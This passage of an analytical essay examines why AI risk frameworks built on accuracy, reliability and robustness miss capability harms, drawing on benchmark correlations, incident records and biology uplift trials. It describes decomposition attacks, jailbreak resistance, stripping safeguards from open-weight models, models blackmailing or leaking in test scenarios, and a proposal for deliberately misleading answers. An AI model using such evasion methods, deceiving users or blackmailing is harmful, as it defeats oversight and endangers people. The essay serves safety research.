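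A more serious problem for the argument is that safeguards can be robust too. Making a model's refusals harder to evade improves its robustness and reduces misuse. In the basic toy model, raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.95 makes an intruder's project about 5.6 times as likely to succeed. A safeguard that stopped half of such projects would then have to stop about 91% of them to keep the risk the same. Developers may manage this, in which case the model becomes more reliable without the harm increasing.

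A robustness score may not reveal whether a model has become more consistent at helping an intruder or at refusing to. One test that Rabanser and colleagues use compares an agent's performance on the original instructions with its performance on paraphrases. A model that writes an exploit however the intruder words the request is robust by this measure, as is one that refuses every wording, provided that the evaluator counts refusal as the right answer.

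The third premise therefore needs a restriction: a better score *at the task the attacker wants done* does not lower the harm, and can raise it. Musheno similarly lists reliability, along with speed, scale and concealment, among the things that can make a capability significantly more dangerous.

### Frameworks contain more than these properties

The argument concludes that a framework built only from failure-oriented properties can't represent capability harms. This conclusion doesn't apply to any major framework as a whole, because none consists only of reliability, accuracy and robustness. NIST's also has entries such as "safe" and fairness.

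Some guidance built on NIST's framework mentions dangerous capabilities explicitly. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett et al., 2025) lists impacts and factors that can lead to harm, including a model's ability to provide information for making weapons and to manipulate or deceive people harmfully. It lists the trustworthiness characteristics separately. An organisation that follows the whole document should therefore consider weapons, but one that uses only the list of characteristics might not.

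*The AI risk repository* (Slattery et al., 2024) shows why a list of properties needs entries for both failure and capability. Its taxonomy has one category for systems that fail because they lack a skill or can't handle unfamiliar conditions, and another for systems that are dangerous because of what they can do.

The argument is strongest against the parts of a framework that people test. Suppose an organisation has numerical scores for accuracy and robustness but only a general statement about safety. The statement would cover the break-in, but the break-in would not lower any of the scores, so higher scores can look like improved safety.

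### Misuse as a failure to refuse

One objection to this argument is that every misuse is a safeguard failure. If a developer has trained a model to refuse criminals, a model that writes an exploit for an intruder has failed to do what the developer required, just as a chatbot fails when it gives the wrong dose. If so, much of the argument is unnecessary, because a framework can cover misuse by treating refusal as one more task at which a model can be accurate, reliable and robust.

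Failure-based terms describe safeguards well. Answering a request that the model should have refused is a false negative, and refusing a legitimate request is a false positive. A safeguard that works in January but not in June is unreliable, and one that fails when an attacker rephrases a request is not robust. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that all failures could be traced to inadequate specification or design, but they still find it useful to distinguish a system that fails to work as intended from one that causes harm by working as intended.

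NIST's own work on attacks against AI systems also supports the objection. According to the OECD's summary, NIST's (2025) taxonomy of these attacks sorts them partly by the property the attacker tries to violate, such as privacy or integrity. For generative AI, it adds "misuse violations". A presentation by Vassilev on NIST's website describes misuse as deliberately getting around technical restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use. By that definition, misuse always involves defeating a safeguard.

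Researchers can also test refusals much as they test other tasks. Each set of requests in the benchmark *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) contains a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious request about the same underlying task. A model should help fully with the benign version, limit its help with the ambiguous one, and refuse or redirect the malicious one where help would directly support harm. The benchmark measures safety, helpfulness, and whether the model responds consistently to reworded versions of an ambiguous request.

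The objection is right that one can describe misuse as failure wherever a developer has required the model to refuse. A framework with a good refusal test therefore represents some capability harms, because a weaker safeguard would lower the model's score.

### What someone must decide before a refusal can fail

Before a refusal test can score answers, someone has to decide which capabilities are dangerous, how much detail makes an answer harmful, and who may have that detail anyway. For instance, providing an exploit is correct if the user is an authorised tester but a failure if the user is an intruder.

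*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The question could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone trying to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect. A model can look for clues in the conversation, but the user can invent them. Wybitul proposes checking credentials, such as a biosafety certificate, before releasing the riskier answers. Under this scheme, an answer can count as an error only after providers and biologists have agreed on categories of risky content and the credentials for each.

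Wybitul also describes decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a harmful request into a series of ordinary-looking questions. Suppose an intruder asks ten such questions, each of which a reasonable reviewer would allow. A test that marks each answer separately would record no failures, but the intruder would still have what they need. To count the series as a failure, someone would have to know how the answers combine into an attack.

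Developers have run into the same difficulty. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes refusal training as brittle for dual-use requests because the user's intent is often unclear from the prompt. It proposes training models to judge whether their answers are safe. A model might then give a general explanation but leave out dangerous details. This avoids guessing the user's intent, but someone still has to decide which details are dangerous.

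People may reasonably disagree about which requests a model should refuse. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to weigh a request's value for attack against its value for defence. It does not prescribe a single policy and is meant to support providers with different tolerances for risk. The same answer could therefore be a success under one provider's policy and a failure under another's, even though the capability and the possible harm to the hospital are the same.

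A defender of the objection could reply that every test requires a prior judgement about which answers are correct. In a test of drug doses, for example, pharmacologists have to establish the correct dose before anyone can call the chatbot wrong. This reply is fair, so the need for a prior judgement doesn't by itself disqualify refusal tests.

But the need to get doses right follows from what the chatbot is for, whereas the need to refuse a particular request depends on what the model can do. If nobody knows that a model can find a new kind of software flaw, nobody writes a requirement to refuse requests for that help, and the model can get a perfect refusal score while helping intruders. Bengio and colleagues report that even developers often can't anticipate specific ways their models will fail, so such gaps are likely.

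A refusal score is also a poor measure of the size of the harm. Suppose two models each answer 1% of intruders' requests, but one model's exploits work 5% of the time and the other's work 95% of the time. Their refusal scores are identical, yet the second model gives intruders 19 times as many working exploits for the same number of requests. An evaluator has to measure the models' capability to tell them apart.

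Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts capability first in its plan for preventing misuse. Under this plan, a developer can argue that a model is safe to deploy because it lacks the ability to do severe harm, using tests of dangerous capabilities as evidence. Once a model has such capabilities, the developer needs safeguards and has to show that they are good enough. Refusal rates matter for judging the safeguards, but they can't show whether the model has the capabilities that make safeguards necessary.

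### Models without safeguards

The objection does not apply when a model has no safeguard. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without going through the developer, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. A developer may also publish a model it never trained to refuse.

Suppose an intruder uses such a model to write an exploit, and the hospital loses its records as a result. The model did what the intruder asked, and no filter or refusal failed. The intruder did not even commit misuse in Vassilev's sense, because there were no technical restrictions to get around.

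The developer may have failed by releasing the model without a safeguard, but that would be a failure in the developer's decision, which the model's reliability, accuracy and robustness scores don't assess. Whether the release is harmful may depend on whether the model can barely write working code or can break into hospital computer systems. Even in the second case, the marginal risk of the release might be small.

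## What benchmarks and incident records show

The toy model assumed that models get better at ordinary and harmful work together. Benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models, can partly test whether this is true of real models.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made the first broad comparison of safety benchmarks with general capability. The title is their word for presenting a more capable model as a safer one. They suspected that many safety scores mostly measured how capable a model was.

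### Safety scores and general capability

Ren and colleagues first gave each model a single capability score. They took the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled the results on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these results that varies most from model to model. If *z*ⱼ is a model's rescaled result on benchmark *j* and *w*ⱼ is that benchmark's weight, the capability score is the sum of *w*ⱼ*z*ⱼ over all 12 benchmarks. Among 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in results, because models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the rest.

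Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with every safety score expressed so that higher meant safer. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings match exactly, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated.

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
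|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| ANLI | Reasoning correctly about sentences chosen to fool earlier models | 82% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts designed to get around refusals | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −88% |
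| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −81% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −86% |

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

TruthfulQA and ANLI roughly test accuracy and robustness, so the more capable models tended to be more accurate, more robust and to have more knowledge about weapons. The figures also limit how weak the correlation between robustness and hazardous knowledge could be. If two rankings have correlations *a* and *b* with a third, their correlation with each other is at least *ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)). General capability has a correlation of 0.815 with ANLI and 0.875 with biology knowledge (now counting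 knowledge as positive), so the minimum is 0.43. If general capability were the only link between them, the correlation would be about 0.71. Choosing among these models by ANLI score would therefore have tended to favor those with more knowledge of hazardous biology.

The jailbreak results are much weaker evidence. With 26 models, chance alone produces a rank correlation of at least 39%, positive or negative, about one time in 20. Only one of the three jailbreak correlations is that large.

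### What the correlations leave open

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, and its correlations with capabilities are negative because Ren and colleagues reversed its score so that higher would mean safer. They write that it "obviously has a negative correlation with capabilities". Without the reversal, the result is that more capable models also score higher on questions about weapons, which is unsurprising. The strength of the correlation is still informative, because it would have been weaker if developers had routinely removed hazardous knowledge from their most capable models.

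Testing a model's knowledge also doesn't establish how much harm it could enable. A model that answers questions about viruses correctly may still give little uplift to someone in a laboratory. Human trials in biology measure that uplift more directly.

The models were also old, and included Llama-3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5, all far behind today's frontier models. And comparing different models can't show what happens when a developer improves one model while strengthening its safeguards.

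### Newer models and different tests

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, eight of which they dropped after quality checks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with rankings on other tests in the same group. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to score worse. The findings held when they analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately, which makes the age of Ren's models less of a worry.

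Refusal was an exception. Models that scored well at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones on tests of over-refusal. This suggests that refusal scores depend a good deal on how cautious a developer decides to make a model.

Desai and colleagues also show that a safety benchmark can measure something other than what it was designed to measure. One question in BBQ, a benchmark for bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks that use a language model as the judge also tended to correlate with one another, whatever the benchmarks were meant to measure. Differences in scoring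 may therefore explain some of the gap between the WMDP and jailbreak results.

Evidence on agents is more mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Its main score correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed correlated at only 0.16. A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on the main score.

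The AgentHarm benchmark measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent can look safe by refusing or by being incompetent. Among the 18 models with results on the three main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B looked safest on AgentHarm. It was also one of the weakest on difficult science questions, so its AgentHarm score may partly reflect inability.

Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can mislead. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between safety on AgentHarm and the ability to recognise harmless records. This looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

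Other studies of agents point in different directions:

- In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' propensity for unsafe behaviour, the correlation between general capability and safety was only about 0.10.
- In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, more capable models were generally safer.
- In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, models with more knowledge were less likely to avoid blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44.

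*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in people's lives, tested 15 models, including some from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score and the widest gap between its capability and harm-avoidance scores.

Ren's finding therefore holds best for tests of what models know. As models' general knowledge increases, so do their hazardous knowledge and many of their scores for accuracy and older kinds of robustness. Tests of what models tend to do show no such consistent pattern, which is expected if these tendencies depend partly on training choices that developers can make separately.

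### The case that failure matters more

These studies all concern models that can do at least some of what people ask. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that many AI systems in use don't work, and that policymakers, journalists and even critics of AI too often assume that they do.

Raji and colleagues cite Michigan's MIDAS system, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. They also cite New York's transit authority, which went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. They argue that if a product doesn't work, nobody needs to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, because it shouldn't be on the market.

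Raji and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint about guidelines to the one made in the argument about capability harm. Drawing on the review by Jobin and colleagues, they say that few ethics guidelines mention that AI might not work as advertised, and that guidelines about preventing wrongdoing mostly address malicious use of AI that does work. Both complaints can be right because they concern different documents, and Raji's applies to broad statements of principle. NIST's framework, published the year after Raji's article, answers much of her complaint by starting from validity and reliability, but it leaves the complaint about capability unanswered.

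Raji and colleagues started with more than 800 cases from a public repository and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They sorted these cases into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and misleading claims about what a product can do. This is a sensible way to learn how systems fail, but because the sample was selected for failure, it cannot be used to estimate what share of all harm comes from failure.

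Part of their argument is also out of date. They called worries about losing control of AI "extremely premature", and pointed out that AI can only be dangerous by working too well if it works at all. Frontier models now meet that condition in some areas, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. Their progress doesn't help people whom a bad fraud detector accuses, and agencies can keep buying bad detectors however good the best models get.

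### Failure, misuse and ordinary use in the records

*The AI risk repository*, by Slattery and colleagues, had collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by its March 2026 version. It classified 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, with the rest unclear or uncoded. These percentages describe the risks that frameworks discuss and do not measure the actual balance between failure and misuse. A risk that ten frameworks mention may never have happened, and the repository does not record likelihood or severity.

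The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI, and one snapshot has 988 incidents labelled with these categories. Of the incidents, 560 (57%) are unintentional, 416 (42%) intentional and 12 neither. By type of risk, 283 come under malicious actors and misuse, and 261 under system safety, failures and limitations. Of those 261, 253 involve a lack of capability or robustness.

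"Intentional" here means that the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, with or without malice. Only 283 incidents come under misuse, so at least 133 of the 416 intentional ones belong to another category, such as discrimination, and the intentional count overstates misuse. The label may also cover some ordinary uses in which a company foresaw the harm and went ahead.

Later counts lean further towards misuse. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies the same categories to a larger set of incidents, attributes 35% to malicious actors and 22% to system failures. For 2025 alone, malicious actors account for 57%. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, and its current overview still describes about half as intentional. The initiative's timeline shows that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share from lack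 of capability or robustness fell.

A language model assigned these labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool as a proof of concept that still misclassifies some incidents. These errors matter more for small differences between categories than for a gap as wide as 57% compared with a few years earlier.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), two members of the team read and coded 499 incidents by hand, all involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. They recorded every cause that applied, so one incident can fall into several categories.

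| Source | Incidents | Technical failure | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, earlier snapshot | 988, all kinds of AI | 261 (26%) | 283 (29%) |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, older tracker | About 1,200, all kinds of AI | 22% | 35% |
| Li and colleagues | 499, generative AI only | 118 (24%) | 198 (40%) |

The 118 technical failures in the last row are problems from development and evaluation, including 56 cases of hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. Li and colleagues put problems with data collection and quality in a separate group. The table leaves out another 80 incidents (16%) of what they call undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as students handing in AI-written work or magazines receiving large numbers of AI-written stories. Many of these are closer to ordinary use than to misuse or failure, because the person using the model got what they wanted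 and the harm was to someone else.

Li and colleagues call all of these causes "failure modes", including malicious use. Yet they recorded a failed safety guardrail in only 13 incidents and weakness against adversarial prompts in 19. At least 166 of the 198 cases of malicious use therefore have no recorded safeguard failure, even if all 32 of those incidents involved malicious use. Some reports probably omitted safeguard failures. But where reports identified the tool used to make fake sexual images, it used an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion, which people can run without the developer's safeguards. This is some evidence against treating every misuse as a failure to refuse.

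Most malicious cases are also capability harms, because they involve fake images, voices or videos that do more damage when they are more convincing. In the older version of the tracker, 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, which are not the harms that dominate discussion of dual-use models. Records like these show that misuse is common but provide little evidence about weapons.

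### Why the counts mislead

Incident counts have risen quickly. The Stanford AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). This does not mean that AI became more than twice as dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that such counts combine three things, which one can write as a product:

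recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that someone records

If use doubles and the share of harms that people record rises by a fifth, the count becomes 2.4 times as large with no change in harm per use. That would account for nearly all of the rise from 149 to 362. With different assumptions, the same figures could mean that AI became either more or less dangerous.

The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. A few of the 2025 entries described many people at once, so their software estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Entries rose sixfold, while estimated cases rose at least 5,000-fold.

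Databases also differ in what they include. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) found actual harm in only 81 of 336 records (24%) in which a generative AI agent had acted. Many of the others were security disclosures or research demonstrations. The researchers warn that the percentage reflects how the records were collected and can't be used as a measure of risk.

News coverage shapes most of the records. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the AI Incident Database, describes its contents as almost exclusively English-language media reports, which favour surprising or controversial events. A fake video of a politician is more likely to be reported than a benefits system wrongly rejecting an applicant. This probably inflates the share of incidents attributed to misuse. However, some misuse is also missing, because fraudsters rarely disclose which model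 wrote their emails and victims may never find out that AI was involved.

Harms from ordinary use are the most likely to be missing from incident databases. Li and colleagues found only one incident each of job loss, addiction and over-reliance among their 499. They explain that the databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months or years seldom appear, and the counts therefore don't measure how common those harms are. Similarly, sexual deepfakes and grooming are prominent in the 1,331 incidents involving children that *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers, but slower harms such as emotional dependence are not.

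Companies disclose the risk of system failures far more often than the risk of harm to society. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and compared 1,901 of them with the risk sections of the companies' filings to the US securities regulator. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society such as disinformation or damage to the news media. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet's filings before and after did not mention that type of risk. US companies have to disclose risks that matter to investors, so their filings may barely mention harms to others, such as newspapers.

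### Frequency and severity

Even a perfect count of incidents would not show whether failure or misuse matters more, because incidents differ in severity. Suppose that AI errors cause 1,000 incidents a year, each costing $10,000, and that one AI-assisted break-in costs a hospital group $50 million. Errors make up 99.9% of the incidents but only a sixth of the loss. A failure can also be more severe than a misuse. One faulty system, MIDAS, wrongly accused more than 20,000 people, while a malicious deepfake may have a single victim.

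The available severity ratings don't resolve this. Mylius's tool rates physical harm, financial loss, damage to democratic norms and other harms on separate scales, and he doesn't claim that the same level on two scales is equally bad. From spot checks, he estimates that the tool's ratings may differ from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. Li and colleagues sometimes had to assume the worst. For example, when a report said that a chatbot had convinced someone to have their dog put down, they couldn't tell whether the decision was wrong, so they coded the incident as if it was.

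Rare disasters are especially hard to assess from incident records, because a record can be empty even when the risk is not small. If a certain kind of attack had the same chance of happening every year, ten years without one would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an annual chance of up to 26%. Assuming a constant chance is unrealistic for attacks that depend on what models can do, since the models people will use next year did not exist for most of those ten years.

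## Help with biological and chemical weapons

Incident records contain very little evidence about weapons, and researchers don't want to wait for an attack to find out whether AI makes one easier. Instead, they run experiments that measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than without one.

In a typical uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to use either a model and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempt the same harmless tasks, which resemble part of a dangerous project. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more determined than people who don't.

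Suppose a share *p*₁ of people succeed with the model and a share *p*₀ succeed without it. Researchers can report uplift as the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀, the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀, or the odds ratio, where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). The two ratios are easy to confuse, but a rise from 50% to 80% gives a ratio of 1.6 and an odds ratio of 4. All of these figures apply only to the people, models and tasks in the trial. A trained virologist might gain much more or much less than a novice from the same model.

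### Answering questions and writing plans

The largest effects come from work people do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten had no science background and answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47 had a science background and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with models or without. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all from 2025.

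Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate, but the 95% confidence interval they give, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.5 times as high. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with models scored 28%, novices without them 5%, and experts using only the internet 22%. The experts were limited to 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices.

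Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On one test the models scored 60% and the assisted novices 42%, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. On a long virology task, having a model made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone doing the task had received the key research paper and didn't need a model to find it. Zhang and colleagues also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence.

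The UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, found that people with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol compared with people without one. These were written plans, which someone would still have to carry out. If 10% of people could write a workable protocol unaided, this ratio would mean about 34% could with a model. If 50% could unaided, about 82% could with a model.

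### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could do that. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, without involving a dangerous one. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned access to frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. Participants had a goal for each task but no instructions, chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial was more a test of the models' capability than of their safeguards.

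The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant effect but didn't rule one out, because the interval includes both a drop in the success rate to about a quarter and a rise to 2.6 times.

The smaller outcomes, however, tended to favor the group with models. Of the participants with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without (*p* = 0.059), and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. The exception was finishing a task in which participants chose components on a computer and then assembled them by hand.

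The researchers later pooled the five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main one had too few successes to be informative, so it is weaker evidence. The trial's organisers at Active Site say in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the results give them some confidence that there was no large effect.

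### Wrong advice in the transcripts

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a policy research institute, published a reanalysis of the trial's records. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the assembly task, in which the group with models had finished behind. The first stage needed no manual skill, only working out from supplied data which components to use and how to combine them. A model with enough context ought to be good at this.

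The original count was lenient, because a person who requested several components passed if the right ones were among them. By that count, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials for the task, and 56 of those 60 requested the right ones, but only 12 finished. This made it look as if nearly everyone knew what to do but most couldn't do the physical work. Rodriguez and colleagues used the laboratory notebooks to record what each person had used in their last attempt.

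| Outcome of the assembly task, group with models | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong components | 27 |
| Used the right components but an unsuitable method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not finish | 17 |
| Finished | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them finished. Success at the manual stage could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper figure because the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who planned well may have been more careful at everything. The other 17 failed even with a workable plan, so a lack of manual skill did stop people.

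The conversations with the models help explain the bad plans. Mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice at this stage, and did worse when participants asked poor questions. Hong and colleagues had also noticed models producing wrong answers on this task, but their count of requested materials did not show how much this might matter. Checking for these errors is slow, and METR (2026) asks in its lessons from the trial how anyone is to find them in hundreds of pages of conversation.

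A rough calculation suggests that better advice might have doubled the number of people who succeeded. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48% had a workable plan, and 41% of those succeeded. If better advice had raised the share with a workable plan to 95% without changing anyone's manual skill, about 24 people (39%) would have succeeded instead of 12 (20%). This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the people with bad plans were as good at the bench as the rest. It also covers only one task, and the main outcome required three.

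According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the researchers found, and handle low-quality questions much better. The researchers suggest that a new trial could find more uplift, which seems likely but is still a prediction. Testing a new model on the old questions shows that its advice has improved, but a novice still has to ask for that advice, believe it and act on it. The recount also covers only the group with models. People with just the internet may have made as many wrong choices. If so, the models' errors would explain why the models didn't help, but not why the group using them finished behind.

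### Other explanations for the null result

Tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to write down, seems to explain only part of the result. Many people attribute the result to it, and this fits with both groups naming YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. But growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, and both groups did better at it than the researchers expected. Models also seemed to help most with growing cells and did worst on a task that began with a purely computational problem, the reverse of what one would expect if manual skill were the only obstacle.

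Participants may also have used the models badly. All had four hours of training, yet 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped. Bad questions are also hard to separate from bad advice, because when a vague question gets a wrong answer, either a clearer question or a more robust model could have prevented the error.

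The trial also had limited statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of people to complete the core tasks without models and 40% with them. With only nine completions in total, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Two more successes among the people with models would have put that group ahead.

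The trial could have missed an effect because it had low statistical power. The other explanations are reasons the effect itself may have been small, and all of these explanations can be true at once. Among the reasons for a small effect, new models are most likely to change wrong advice.

### The sceptics' case

People who doubt that chatbots will enable bioterrorism can cite the forecasts from a companion survey. Subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The actual figures were 6.6% without models and 5.2% with them. The forecasters overestimated how easy the work was and expected models to help much more than they did.

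The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Someone else equipped the laboratory, bought the materials, split the work into tasks and switched off the classifiers. Hong and colleagues warn that participants never had to combine the steps into a whole project, and a weapon would need further stages the trial left out. An attacker with enough training to do all this may need little help from a model, which would keep the model's marginal risk low.

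In other ways the trial was harder than real life. Participants couldn't ask anyone for help, work outside their sessions or continue after eight weeks, and a determined attacker could do all three. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. The sceptics still seem right about the case the trial tested, a novice working alone with a model from mid-2025. Trials are too slow to settle the question for each new model. This one cost $1.9 million and, according to METR, took the full attention of four people for over a year.

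### Unreliability as an unplanned barrier

If Rodriguez and colleagues are right, wrong advice happened to hold back some people who would otherwise have finished. A developer who corrects those answers gets a better score on an accuracy benchmark, but also removes an obstacle for novices with harmful projects. Robustness to badly worded questions especially helps novices, because they are more likely to ask them.

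This is fairly direct evidence that better scores can raise capability harms, although it comes from well-meaning participants on one task. This doesn't mean developers should leave the errors in. Students and medical researchers get the same wrong advice, and companies want to sell them a better product. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks on the grounds that agents can help scientists only if they interpret evidence reliably. Ordinary product improvement removes barriers like these errors, possibly without anyone noticing when it happens.

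Models' errors were never a very dependable barrier either. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 83% of the novices with models tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when models gave different answers. Zhang and colleagues also suggest deliberately giving plausible but misleading answers, which they think may deter misuse better than refusals because a user who meets a refusal knows to look elsewhere. A model that did this would be inaccurate on purpose, and if it mistook an honest scientist for an attacker, the scientist could lose months, a much worse outcome than a refusal.

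### A drug-discovery model with its aim reversed

The best-known example involving chemical weapons used drug-discovery software, not a chatbot, and predates ChatGPT. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues describe working with software that proposes molecules for new medicines, rewarding predicted benefit and penalising predicted toxicity. As an exercise for a conference on the misuse of science, they reversed the penalty so that the software favoured toxic molecules. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new and predicted to be more toxic than the known ones.

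The software worked both times. Its toxicity predictions can be used to keep poisons out of medicines or to find poisons, so a more accurate predictor would be better at both. Its accuracy score would be the same before and after the reversal, because only the use of the predictions changed.

The researchers made none of the molecules. Some may be impossible to make, or less toxic than predicted. The people running the software were also professionals who understood its output. The exercise therefore demonstrated a dual-use capability but did not measure uplift.

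### Anthropic's five cases

Urbina and colleagues knew which way they had set the penalty, but a company monitoring a stranger's biology research has much less information to judge it by. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes activity the company had disrupted since December 2025, including five cases of biology research that could have supported weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in two of these cases, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Such work gives a virus new or stronger properties, and scientists also do it to learn how pandemics might start.

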